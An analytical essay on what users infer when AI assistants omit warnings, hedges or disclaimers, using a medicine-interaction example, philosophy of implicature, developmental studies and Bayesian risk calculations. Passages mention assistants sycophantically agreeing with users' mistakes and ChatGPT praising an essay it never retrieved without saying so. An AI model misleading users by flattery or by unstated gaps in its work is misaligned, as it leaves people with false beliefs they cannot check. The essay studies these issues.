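# How users interpret missing caveats and warnings from AI assistants

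## What is a missing caveat, and what might a user conclude from it?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude often qualify their answers by advising the user to see a doctor, adding that their information may be out of date, or pointing out that they are not lawyers. They do not qualify every answer, and a user used to these caveats may infer something from a missing one. Philosophers of language, psychologists and safety engineers have studied the same kind of inference in conversation, product labels and alarm systems.

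Suppose a user has ibuprofen and aspirin, which are painkillers, and sertraline, an antidepressant, and asks an assistant about taking each pair together. The assistant warns the user to check with a pharmacist before combining ibuprofen with either aspirin or sertraline. For aspirin with sertraline, it says that many people take both and describes what each is for, but gives no warning. The user notices the difference and takes the aspirin.

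That was a mistake. The NHS, Britain's health service, asks people in its *Cautions with other medicines* for ibuprofen to tell their doctor first if they take aspirin or sertraline. It asks the same about sertraline in its *Cautions with other medicines* for aspirin. All three pairs therefore needed a warning, and the user got only two. If the last question had been about ibuprofen and paracetamol, an answer with no warning would have been fine, because that pair is usually safe according to The Mirror's *NHS says 11 groups should speak to doctor before taking ibuprofen*. That answer would have looked much the same as the one that left out a needed warning.

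A caveat is missing when an answer leaves it out and the user had reason to expect it if it applied. Here, the two earlier warnings gave the user that reason. An answer about the capital of Australia isn't missing a pharmacist warning, because nobody would expect one there. If the assistant had never warned anyone about any medicine, the user could also conclude little from the lack of a warning.

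### Warnings, hedges, disclaimers and standing notices

A caveat is any statement inside an answer that limits it. It can take several forms:

- A safety warning tells the user that an action or substance can cause harm: "Taking these together can cause bleeding, so ask a pharmacist first."
- A hedge expresses doubt about a claim: "I think you should leave eight hours between them, but this may be out of date."
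- A disclaimer concerns the assistant's own standing: "I am not a doctor."

A standing notice, such as "AI can make mistakes", differs from a caveat because it is a fixed line in the interface that users see whatever the answer contains.

People who write about disclaimers define them differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for how its models should behave (most recently revised in August 2026), calls for a concise disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions. The disclaimer can either state that the assistant is not a professional or recommend seeking qualified help. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) used a narrower definition. It counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but excluded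 suggestions to consult a physician, because these do not tell the user about the model's own limits. It found that the share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, but an answer without one could still have told the user to see a doctor. Under this definition, both of the warned answers in the medicines example would count as having no disclaimer.

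A web page about aspirin and ibuprofen shows the difference between a warning and a standing notice. Patient.info's *Can I take Aspirin and Boots ibuprofen together?* advises against the combination because ibuprofen can stop aspirin from attaching to blood cells and thinning the blood. It says that anyone taking daily low-dose aspirin for their heart should ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. The page also has a general disclaimer further down, which could be deleted without losing any information about the two drugs, whereas deleting the warning would remove what the reader came to find out.

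This is because a standing notice never varies. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's own notice to check important facts as "independent of model responses". The user with the three medicines would see it under the aspirin and sertraline answer whether the pair were harmless or deadly, so it can't help them tell which is true. The notice does carry the general information that the assistant makes mistakes and users should check what matters, but this applies equally to every answer.

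A caveat that appears only some of the time is different, because its appearance depends on the assistant's warning policy, the rule or habit that determines when it warns. If the assistant warns more often about dangerous pairs than about safe ones, a warning is evidence of danger, and its absence is at least some evidence of safety. If warnings vary for unrelated reasons, the user can't learn much from either. OpenAI's rule of thumb for hedges is that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when the doubt is greater or the stakes are higher. If an assistant followed this rule perfectly, the user could take the lack of a hedge to mean that any remaining doubt was too small to matter.

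A caveat can therefore also turn into a standing notice through overuse. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medically related answer, adapted to the severity of the case and the type of question. Within medicine, an identical "I am not a doctor" in every answer would work like the fixed line at the bottom of the screen. Only the part that adapts could help a user tell a risky question from a routine one.

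### Four conclusions a user might draw

The user's decision to take the aspirin is consistent with at least four conclusions: that what the assistant wrote is true, that the assistant is confident of it, that taking the two medicines together is safe, or that the assistant approves of the plan. When the adviser is a well-informed friend, these tend to be true together. If a pharmacist friend watches you swallow two pills and says nothing, you can probably draw all four conclusions. With an AI assistant, it is more likely that some are true and others are not.

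A user might take a missing caveat to mean that the assistant is confident and its answer is true. Confidence here means that the system assigns its answer a high probability of being right, which doesn't require it to feel sure. Text can sound certain without such confidence, as an example in OpenAI's rules shows. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text by a fixed formula. A language model may have memorised the hash of "hello", which is all over the web, but if asked for the hash of "gremlin" without a tool to calculate it, the model will most likely make one up. OpenAI counts a wrong hash introduced by "I believe" as a violation, and the same hash with no qualification as a worse one. In the unqualified version, nothing warns the user that the answer is wrong and that the model has no good basis for confidence in it. A hedged answer can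 also be right, as when a model writes "If I remember correctly" before the correct hash of "hello".

An answer's truth also doesn't determine whether it is safe to act on. Suppose someone asks whether aspirin and ibuprofen both relieve headaches. "Yes, both do" is true, but Patient.info advises against taking them together. Or suppose an assistant approves taking ibuprofen with paracetamol because both are anti-inflammatory drugs. Doctors don't class paracetamol as one, so the reason is wrong, but taking the two together is fine for most people.

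Approval differs from the other conclusions because it concerns the user's plan as a whole and may have nothing to do with physical danger. In one of OpenAI's cases, a user who is fed up with missing promotions wants a resignation letter for the next day. The assistant has a record that this user is saving for a house and values a stable income. OpenAI's preferred answer raises the conflict before drafting anything, and OpenAI marks immediately writing a professional letter without comment as a violation. Even if nothing in that letter is false or unsafe, the user might conclude that the assistant, which knew about the house, thought quitting was a good idea. But silence does not always imply approval. When a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, OpenAI wants the assistant to write one. Its model answer makes the case without adding that there is another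 side, and the user can conclude only that the assistant did as it was asked.

The kind of caveat that is missing affects which of these conclusions a user is tempted to draw. A missing hedge may suggest that the answer is true or that the assistant is confident, while a missing safety warning may suggest that the action is safe. It is less clear what a missing disclaimer suggests. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, as saying that removing disclaimers "will make people less worried that this tool will hallucinate" or give false medical advice. This prediction is about whether people believe the answer is true. They may or may not also think the treatment is safe for them, and an experiment that measured only trust in the assistant would not settle that.

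### Why a caveat can be missing

At least six different things could have produced the bare answer about aspirin and sertraline.

The simplest explanation for a missing caveat is that there was no hazard to warn about. The user assumed this, and in the paracetamol version of the story, they would have been correct.

Alternatively, there was a hazard and the assistant missed it. It may have lacked the fact about the medicines or a fact about the user, such as a history of stomach ulcers. Sometimes the assistant loses a fact it was given earlier. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant messages, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Someone who mentioned their sertraline two hundred messages ago and now asks only about aspirin could get an answer suited to someone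 who doesn't take an antidepressant.

The assistant may also have omitted the caveat because it had already given it. If its earlier answer on sertraline included "check with a pharmacist before adding any painkiller to this", then repeating the warning for aspirin would be redundant, and a considerate human adviser might skip it too. A user who concludes from the omission that the two drugs are safe together has misread it, because the earlier warning still applies.

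A caveat may also be missing because someone asked for none. That could be a user who demanded a yes or no, or a business that built a product on the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. The medical disclaimer is one of these defaults, and a developer can turn it off with an explicit instruction. Hedges are even easier to remove because context alone can override them, so a user who prefers brisk answers might lose them without asking.

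*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, likewise lets business customers adjust Claude's defaults through instructions that the user may not be able to see. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays. If a passenger brings up the weather, Claude should explain that it cannot discuss it. A passenger who doesn't ask won't hear about a storm, and shouldn't conclude from Claude's silence that the weather is good. Whatever the business wants, Claude should by default still give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, but many ordinary drug interactions are presumably not serious enough for this to apply.

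A fifth possibility is that the company changed the model's style. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model, OpenAI promised fewer disclaimers and unnecessary caveats after users complained that the previous version was overly cautious or preachy. It printed both versions' answers to a question about calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. The question carried the same risk both times, but the old model opened with a long account of what it could not help with, while the new one asked for the draw weight and the arrow's mass and started on the physics.

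The same update also made the model more accurate, which makes the missing caveats harder for users to interpret. OpenAI reports that on questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, the rate of made-up claims fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web and by 19.7% when it could not. A user who noticed fewer caveats in March 2026 was therefore seeing the effects of both better accuracy and a new style, and could not tell how much each contributed. Such changes are frequent, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record five updates to the tone or style of its everyday models between January and May 2026. They can also take effect partway through a chat. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models on March 11, existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones. A user could have asked about two pairs of medicines on the Tuesday and the last pair on the Thursday, in the same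 chat, and been comparing how two different models use caveats.

Finally, the warning may be missing by chance. A language model normally chooses each word or part of a word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce a warning on one attempt and none on the next. Sharma and colleagues put every question to every model three times to allow for this. If an assistant attached warnings to two answers in three at random, regardless of the medicines, it would produce the sequence this user saw (warning, warning, nothing) about one time in seven.

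A missing warning about taking the two medicines together has six possible explanations, and the user sees the same answer in every case. Only one of them, that there is no hazard, supports the conclusion that the combination is safe. If the assistant failed to recognise the hazard, or had already warned about it, there is a hazard. Instructions, style changes and chance can remove a warning whether or not the combination is dangerous. The missing warning still has some value as evidence, because the absence of a hazard might be by far the most common explanation. Calculating how much the user should lower their estimate of the risk requires knowing how common that explanation is compared with the others.

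### What users infer, and what they should

The two central questions are what users actually infer when a caveat is missing and what they would be justified in inferring.

What users infer from a missing caveat and what they would be justified in inferring are separate questions that need different evidence. To answer the first, researchers have to show people answers with and without caveats and measure what they believe or do. Answering the second requires examining how often assistants warn when there is a hazard, how often they warn when there is none, and what else affects whether they warn. If users ignore missing caveats, they learn nothing from the absence of a warning, even when the assistant's warning policy is excellent. But if they rely on missing caveats and the policy is poor, then the two good warnings about ibuprofen helped to cause the mistake with the aspirin.

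## When does leaving something unsaid communicate something?

People often convey things they don't say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies, "I have to work." Alan will take this as a no, although Barb hasn't mentioned the party. Paul Grice, the philosopher who first studied such cases systematically, called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. If Barb does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying. An assistant could mislead a user in the same way, as when everything it said about aspirin and sertraline was true but the user still came away with a false belief.

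### From "no warning" to "no hazard"

Grice treated conversation as a joint activity with a purpose. His cooperative principle, which Klieber quotes in *Your Silence Speaks Volumes* (2021), tells speakers to make each contribution "such as is required" by that purpose at that point in the exchange. Several maxims fill this in. Under the maxim of Quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Relation requires the speaker to be relevant, and Manner to be clear, brief and orderly. (There is also a maxim of Quality, against saying what you believe to be false or lack evidence for, but it matters less for what people leave out.)

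The word "some" is the textbook example. If Alice tells you that some of the students passed the exam, you will probably conclude that others failed. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) explains that this inference assumes that Alice is trying to be informative, that she knows all the results, and that "all of the students passed" would have been relevant and more informative. Since she didn't say that, she presumably thinks it's false.

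The user who took the aspirin could have reasoned in much the same way:

1. I asked about taking aspirin with sertraline, and the answer contained no warning.
2. The assistant is cooperative, so it tries to tell me what I need to know.
3. It regards a dangerous interaction as relevant to someone who is about to take both.
4. It could have mentioned one cheaply, in a single sentence.
5. So if it believed there was a dangerous interaction, it would have said so. It doesn't believe there is one.
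6. It knows the relevant facts about both medicines, so it would believe in the interaction if there were one.
7. So there is no dangerous interaction.

Strictly, a user who reasons from a missing warning should conclude only that there is no hazard worth mentioning. A tiny risk might not justify even one sentence, so this reasoning doesn't rule it out.

A user who doesn't assume that the assistant is knowledgeable can conclude from a missing warning about sertraline only that the assistant doesn't believe there is a risk. That is also true of someone who has never heard of the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "some". Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she answers, "Some athletes smoke." She conveys that she doesn't know about the rest, although in another conversation the same words would convey that not all athletes smoke.

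The other assumptions can fail too. An aspirin advertiser is not being cooperative in the required sense. If the user had asked which of the two medicines was older, an interaction between them would not have been relevant. And if the user had demanded a one-word answer, a warning would no longer have been easy to add, because it would have broken the user's rule.

Even when nothing has obviously gone wrong, people don't always infer something from what is left unsaid. For example, how often they take "some" to mean "not all" varies considerably from sentence to sentence. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) describes implicature as systematic but not automatic, which seems about right.

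### What an omission conveys by itself

In *Omissive Implicature* (2016), the philosopher Eric Swanson argues that when listeners expect a speaker to say something and the speaker visibly doesn't, the speaker conveys that they "didn't have sufficient reason, all things considered, to say" it. He calls this an omissive implicature.

A user can infer from a missing warning only that the assistant lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to give one. Those considerations include whether the hazard is real, but also manners, legal exposure, the time available and what the user already knows. An assistant can therefore be certain of a hazard and still lack sufficient reason to mention it. To conclude that the assistant believes there is no hazard, the user must also assume that it had all the relevant facts and that its beliefs, rather than some other consideration, explain the omission.

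Politeness can keep listeners from inferring that a speaker rejects a stronger statement just because it was left unsaid. Swanson imagines a nurse who tells a patient in a waiting room, "You can come in now." The nurse has not said "You have to come in now", but no patient would conclude that going in is optional, because the stronger sentence would have sounded pushy and that is enough to explain why the nurse avoided it. An assistant trained not to sound preachy might likewise leave out "you shouldn't take these together", and the user would be wrong to infer that the assistant had no objection.

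Swanson's example of professional duty involves a spokesperson for U.S. Steel, which wanted to distance itself from the brutal use of convict labour in Alabama in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. When an interviewer pressed him on whether a certain site held convicts' graves, he replied, "Possibly, quite possibly", but said he was unable to tell the interviewer that it did. His duty to his employer fully explains why he didn't say yes, so it would be a mistake to infer that he thought the answer was no. Swanson argues that he conveyed that the answer was yes. A shop's AI assistant whose instructions forbid it to criticise the shop's products is in a similar position, except that customers may not know about the instructions.

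Speakers also leave things out to be brief, including things they think the listener already knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, built a voice assistant that does this deliberately. People watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and had to click on any that became critical. If a briefing had already told someone to expect trouble with the battery on drone 3, the assistant could say "battery low" instead of "drone 3, battery low", implying that the listener knew which drone it meant. The assistant also didn't have enough speaking time to mention every problem, so it left some out altogether, as did the more conventional assistant used for comparison. Anyone who took silence about a drone to mean it was fine would have missed real problems.

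This reasoning also faces what linguists call the symmetry problem. The assistant left out a warning about aspirin and sertraline, which suggests that the pair is safe. But it also left out "these are safe to take together", which a cooperative and knowledgeable assistant would have said if it believed so, and the same reasoning therefore suggests that the pair is dangerous. These conclusions can't both be right. Swanson gives the example "Prayer is permitted here", which normally suggests that prayer is not required, even though the speaker didn't say that prayer was optional either. He doubts that any rule without exceptions settles such cases. Listeners consider which message would be more useful to convey, which would be more surprising, and what the setting calls for.

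For most everyday questions, these considerations favour reading a missing warning as a sign of safety. Hazards are the exception, so people expect to be told about them, and recipes for ordinary food don't usually say that it is safe to eat. The aspirin question is less clear. The user had asked about taking the two medicines together, but the answer only described what each was for. A suspicious reader might have taken the lack of a "yes" as a hint that the combination was unsafe, just as an employer might doubt a candidate whose reference dwells on their handwriting.

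Several explanations often fit an omission equally well. Grice held that the speaker then conveys only that one or another of them is correct. An assistant that omits a warning would therefore convey something like "there is no hazard, or I have already warned you, or someone told me to keep this short".

Swanson also thinks that omissive implicatures can build up over a long period, even when no single omission is surprising. His examples are philosophers who wrote at length about rights and personhood but never about colonial conquest, thereby conveying that it wasn't important enough to discuss. The mathematician Georg Cantor, who wrote about set theory, conveyed no such thing. Similarly, someone who has asked an assistant fifty questions about their medicines and never seen alcohol mentioned might conclude that drinking is fine, even though no single answer would have suggested it.

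### Children and the under-informative teacher

Developmental psychologists have found that young children learn from what an informed teacher leaves out. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a new toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection, with all four functions hidden. For one group, an adult said she would show them how her toy worked and then made it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult broke off immediately afterwards as if interrupted. For a third group, an adult who seemed to have just found the toy made it squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration.

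The children who had seen the complete lesson mostly played with the squeaker and discovered fewer of the toy's other functions than the rest, who explored more widely. The lesson contained nothing false, and no one told the children that squeaking was all the toy could do. They seem to have reasoned that a teacher who knew the toy would have shown them anything else worth seeing.

Each comparison group removes one of the assumptions behind the inference. The adult who stumbled on the squeaker didn't know the toy, so her not showing its light was no evidence that it lacked one. The interrupted adult knew the toy but had another reason to stop. Four- and five-year-olds treated the same omission differently in these cases, much as they should under Swanson's account. But the children who did draw the inference were wrong, since the toy had three more functions.

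In *Sins of Omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) tested how children respond when a teacher leaves something out. Six- and seven-year-olds first explored a toy, so they knew whether it had one function or four. They then watched a teacher demonstrate one function to a puppet. Children rated the teacher lower when the toy had four functions, even though the demonstration was identical. In a second experiment, the teacher went on to show six-year-olds a single function of a new toy. Those who had seen this teacher omit functions explored the new toy more broadly.

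So children seem to read more or less into an omission depending on what they know about the teacher. Adults do something similar with language. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments using odd sentences such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", where "all" would be the natural word. Readers thought such sentences made more sense when they came from a non-native speaker. When two speakers had both moved from China, readers were lenient only towards the one with the strong accent. Readers had another explanation for that speaker's missing "all", so they read less into it.

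The children in the second study knew what the teacher was leaving out because they had already played with the toy. An assistant's users have difficulty getting that kind of information. The person who took the aspirin had no similar way to check the answer and may never learn that a warning was missing.

### Taking the inference back

Speakers can cancel a conversational implicature. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" can remove the suggestion that some don't by adding "Indeed, all do", without contradicting themselves. Context can also cancel an implicature, for instance when the speaker obviously lacks full information.

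An assistant could cancel the suggestion that aspirin and sertraline are safe together by adding "I have not checked interactions." The user can then no longer assume that the assistant has the relevant facts, so they can't infer from the missing warning that there is no hazard. This gives them a reason to ask a pharmacist, even though the assistant hasn't said that there is a hazard.

A standing notice can't cancel the inference that users draw from a missing warning, because it doesn't identify anything the assistant left undone. To cancel it well, the assistant has to be specific. If it said "I have checked for bleeding risks but not for anything else," the user could still take the lack of a bleeding warning as a sign that the assistant found no bleeding risk, without assuming the same about other risks.

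Cancelling the implication by saying "I have not checked interactions" creates another problem, because that sentence is itself a caveat. If an assistant adds it to some answers, users may start to assume that the assistant has checked whenever the sentence is missing. The assistant therefore has to include the sentence every time it hasn't checked.

Because implicatures can be cancelled, they also appeal to people who want to suggest something without taking responsibility for it. Swanson notes that the U.S. Steel spokesperson could still deny having admitted anything. A company whose assistant describes two medicines pleasantly without a warning could correctly say that the assistant never called them safe.

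### When silence counts as approval

Users may also draw a conclusion when an assistant doesn't correct something they said. Suppose someone asks, "Since sertraline is out of my system by morning, should I take the aspirin with breakfast or after?" Sertraline takes days to leave the body. If the assistant replies "With breakfast, to protect your stomach", the user may conclude that it agrees the sertraline is gone by morning.

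Sanford Goldberg defends the general principle behind this. As Klieber reconstructs his argument, if you assert something and I stay silent, you may assume by default that I haven't rejected it. Since an assertion is either accepted or not, you may assume I have accepted it. If we are trying to exchange reliable information, you may also assume I believe it. Goldberg's reason is that silent rejection is uncooperative. If you tell me "Killer Queen" was Queen's best-selling single and I know it was "Bohemian Rhapsody", my silence risks leaving you, and anyone listening, with a false belief.

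Goldberg acknowledges that the default can fail. There may be no real conversation, as when a stranger on a train won't stop talking. Or the silent person may have had a better reason to stay quiet: the subject was trivial, the setting demanded politeness, or the speaker was a vindictive boss.

Jennifer Lackey thinks these exceptions are too common to count as exceptions. *Silence and Objecting* (Lackey, 2018) points out that people can object only so often, so they save their objections for when they will make a difference, as parents do with teenagers and academics do in department meetings. Prisoners and junior colleagues may find that objecting harms them or achieves nothing, and some cultures discourage it. Often people are just tired or thinking about something else. These reasons are hard to see from outside, so a speaker usually can't tell why a listener stayed silent.

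Goldberg answers the point about power in *Silence Misinterpreted*, where he argues that the default helps explain what is wrong with silencing people. When people cannot safely object, others take their silence as agreement, and that is part of the injury. This defence seems to me too quick to settle the matter, because it explains why the inference does harm but doesn't show that anyone has a right to draw it.

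Klieber adds cases that have nothing to do with power. A couple announce their engagement at dinner, and the woman's father stares at them, finishes his food and leaves the table. He was free to speak and had little to lose by it, but nobody would think he had given his blessing.

Philip Pettit's view falls between Goldberg's and Lackey's. In *Two Concepts of Free Speech* (Pettit, 2018), developing an argument from his *Enfranchising Silence* (1994), he says that silence can express approval only where the law and social norms protect people who speak out. If critics have nothing to fear, their silence suggests that they are content, but in North Korea it suggests nothing, and the authorities can interpret it however they like.

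Most of Lackey's worries don't seem to apply to an assistant, since it has no other demands on its time and the user can't fire it. By her standards, it even seems to have a duty to speak up. *The Duty to Object* (Lackey, 2018) argues that this duty is stronger for people with expertise, when they have little to lose by objecting, and when nobody else will object, as in a private chat with an assistant.

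Pettit's condition is harder to meet. Companies train assistants partly on human preferences, and Stone and Stojnić note in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) that raters often prefer an answer that supports a user's mistake to one that corrects it. This is a known source of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users. Such training can have the same effect on the evidence as a vindictive boss, even without frightening the model, because in both cases objections go missing whether or not there was something to object to. The user also can't see how strong the effect is, which is Lackey's point about hidden reasons.

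The assistant that recommended breakfast, though, built its advice on the user's claim about sertraline, which is better evidence that it accepted the claim than silence would have been. This evidence is not conclusive, because the assistant might have given the same advice about the stomach without the claim, in which case it may have ignored the claim.

An assistant's silence is weaker evidence that it approves of a user's aim than that it accepts a user's assertion. Goldberg's principle is about assertions, and Lackey's duty to object applies only to their content. Someone who asks for a resignation letter hasn't asserted that resigning is wise. Similarly, a librarian who fetches a book about fasting hasn't approved the reader's diet, because fetching books is the librarian's job. The user can reasonably read approval into the letter only if the assistant normally comments on plans that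 look unwise and the request included something it could have commented on.

### Can an assistant imply anything?

This account of cooperation and reasons assumes a speaker. For Grice, an implicature is something a speaker means, and meaning something involves intending the audience to recognise one's intention. Many philosophers doubt that chatbots have such intentions. If they are right, an assistant can't implicate anything in Grice's sense, whether by speaking or by leaving something out.

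Silence is a difficult case for Grice's theory even among humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, expressing something by not speaking falls outside his technical definition, which covers only what people convey by saying something else. Tamburini, in *Saying (nothing) and conversational implicatures*, and Klieber each offer a theory that includes it. Goldberg doesn't think silence has meaning in Grice's sense. He compares it to a parent leaving a broken vase where the other parent will find it, which conveys information without being a message. But he thinks the norms of conversation still entitle people to draw conclusions from silence. On that view, an AI assistant's lack of intentions might not matter much, provided it follows those norms.

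Swanson loosens the requirement in another way, by denying that speakers must aim to have their intentions recognised, since people can implicate things by accident. His account still refers to reasons, so it fits some missing caveats better than others. If an assistant follows a rule about when to warn, it is at least natural to say that the rule gave it no sufficient reason to warn here. But there was no reason for the omission if the warning disappeared because of a random draw between words.

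Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbot output is meaningful, without assuming that chatbots have minds. When Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", they argue, the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true because of the conventions of English. They leave open whether Claude itself means anything by it. Their argument does not obviously extend to a missing caveat, which contains no words for those conventions to apply to. There would have to be a convention about warnings themselves, so that an answer about medicines without a warning counted as saying there was nothing to warn about. Such a convention could perhaps develop if assistants gave warnings consistently enough.

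In their main example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without warning her that it had not retrieved the text. She became suspicious only later, when it failed to mention things that were in her writing. Such praise normally implies that whoever gave it has read the essay, so it misled her whether or not ChatGPT intended anything.

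*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) defines the meaning of a system's output by how human hearers take it. This fits Guinzburg's case, but it is too generous as an account of missing caveats, because it implies that the user who read "safe" into the aspirin answer didn't misread it. It is better to separate what the user understood from what the omission gave them reason to believe. Klieber allows for this distinction with the term "audience-implicature", which is what the hearer takes a silence to convey even if nobody intended it.

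Alternatively, users can treat the assistant as a gauge rather than a speaker. A driver can rely on a fuel gauge without considering anyone's intentions, because the needle moves with the fuel. If the needle sometimes sticks, the driver needs to know how often. On this view, a missing warning is evidence of safety exactly to the extent that warnings correlate with hazards.

The two views lead to different expectations about unfamiliar questions. If you know that a pharmacist is competent and wants to help, you can rely on them to warn you about a medicine you have never discussed before. With a gauge, you need evidence that it works in the conditions you are using it in. But unlike a gauge's readings, an assistant's caveats depend on things like whether you asked it to be brief and what it has already told you, so even a user who treats the assistant purely as a gauge has to pay attention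 to the conversation.

I think the gauge view identifies the right evidence for deciding whether to take the aspirin. Good intentions, if assistants have them, would help the user only by making warnings correspond to hazards, which can be checked directly. The speaker view is more useful for predicting what users will do.

The evidence is mixed. In the drone experiment, which had 114 participants, people understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and they detected more problems when the assistant used the shortened ones. So people can fill in what a machine leaves out, at least when a briefing has given them the missing information. That is easier than working out why a machine has given no message. Hota and Jokinen cite work in which people judged indirect cues differently depending on whether an agent was presented as autonomous or as a tool. Das and colleagues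 describe an earlier experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when told it came from ChatGPT rather than from an adult. They rated ChatGPT's abilities highly but seem not to have thought it cooperative. If the same is true of omissions, people will read less into a missing warning from an assistant than into one from a pharmacist.

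## How much should a missing warning change a user's estimate of risk?

If an assistant works like a gauge, a user needs three numbers to calculate the chance of a hazard after an answer with no warning. The prior is the chance of a hazard before the assistant answers. The hit rate is how often the assistant warns when there is a hazard, and the false-alarm rate is how often it warns when there isn't one.

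### Working out the rule

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an assistant about a different pair of medicines, and 100 of the pairs are hazardous, so the prior is 10%. The assistant has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. (The figures are illustrative.) It warns about 90 of the hazardous pairs and misses 10. It also warns about 180 of the 900 safe pairs and gives no warning about the other 720. Of the 730 people who get no warning, 10 have a hazardous pair, a risk of about 1.4%.

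Among the people who got no warning, the ratio of hazardous to safe pairs is 10 to 720. That is the original ratio, 100 to 900, multiplied by the share of hazardous pairs without a warning (10%) and divided by the share of safe pairs without one (80%). The same steps work for any numbers:

odds of a hazard after no warning = prior odds × (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Under Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a missing warning multiplies the odds of a hazard by (1 − hit rate)/(1 − false-alarm rate). Odds are the chance that the hazard exists compared with the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. The top of the fraction is how often the assistant gives no warning about a real hazard, and the bottom is how often it gives no warning when there is no hazard. If these are 0.1 and 0.8, the fraction is one eighth, and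 the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 72.

If the assistant warns more often about hazardous pairs than about safe ones, the fraction is below 1 and a missing warning lowers the estimated risk. If the assistant attached warnings to two answers in three at random, the fraction would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 10%.

In the medicines example, a missing warning is evidence of lower risk. The 270 people who got a warning now face a risk of 33%, but the average over all 1,000 is still 10%, so the risk for everyone else must have fallen. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses probability to examine the familiar motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The medicines example shows that the motto can't be right as it stands, though it is still a useful reminder that the fall in risk can be very small.

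The result also depends on the user's prior estimate. If the user had good reason to think there was a 50% chance that aspirin and sertraline interact, that estimate should fall to 11% after the same assistant gave no warning.

### The same silence under different policies

The next table keeps the prior at 10% and changes only the warning policy.

| Warning policy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Risk after a warning | Risk after no warning |
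|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Sparing | 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| Caveats switched off | 0% | 0% | no warnings occur | 10% |
| Near-universal | 99% | 95% | 10.4% | 2.2% |

A sparing assistant rarely gives false alarms, so its warnings deserve slightly more attention than a careful assistant's. But it misses 70 of the 100 hazardous pairs, so its silence is only weak evidence that a pair is safe. For someone who has received no warning, the hit rate generally matters much more than the false-alarm rate. If the careful assistant stopped giving false alarms, the risk after silence would fall only from 1.4% to 1.1%.

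The user can't see which policy is in force. If they assume the assistant is careful when a business has switched its caveats off, they will put the risk at 1.4% when it is 10%, about seven times too low.

An assistant with the near-universal policy warns about almost everything. Its warnings are nearly worthless because they raise the user's estimate of risk only from 10% to 10.4%. Its silences look informative because it omits the warning for only one in 100 hazardous pairs but for five in 100 safe pairs. However, silence is so rare (46 answers in 1,000) that the user should wonder whether something else caused it.

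Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has switched caveats off. If a careful assistant gives no warning, this possibility raises the estimated risk from 1.4% to only 2%, because most of its answers have no warning anyway. If the assistant normally warns in nearly every answer, the estimate rises from 2.2% to 6.4%, because a single missing warning makes it slightly more likely than not that caveats are off.

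Using one hit rate for all hazards is also a simplification. Suppose 10 of the 100 hazardous pairs are severe, and the careful assistant catches 99% of severe hazards and 89% of mild ones, for 90% overall. Silence then lowers the risk of a severe interaction from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7,300. If the assistant were instead better at spotting well-known mild interactions than obscure severe ones, users who relied on the same overall hit rate would underestimate the risk of a severe interaction.

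### Why a reliable assistant's lapses mislead more

When an assistant fails to warn about a hazardous pair, even a user who interprets the missing warning correctly will be misled, and more so the higher the assistant's hit rate. Suppose the user starts with a 10% estimate of risk and knows the assistant's hit rate and its false-alarm rate, which is 20%. The missing warning will lower their estimate to 6.5% if the hit rate is 50%, to 1.4% if it is 90%, and to 0.14% if it is 99%.

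A more reliable assistant also misses fewer warnings, so whether more people come to harm depends on how they act on their estimates. Suppose users ask a pharmacist whenever they think the risk is above 5%, and the pharmacist always catches the problem. With a hit rate of 50%, everyone asks, including those who got no warning, and nobody is harmed. If the hit rate rises to 65%, the risk after no warning is 4.6%, so those who got no warning stop asking, and 35 of the 1,000 users take a hazardous pair. At 90% the number falls to 10, and at 99% to one.

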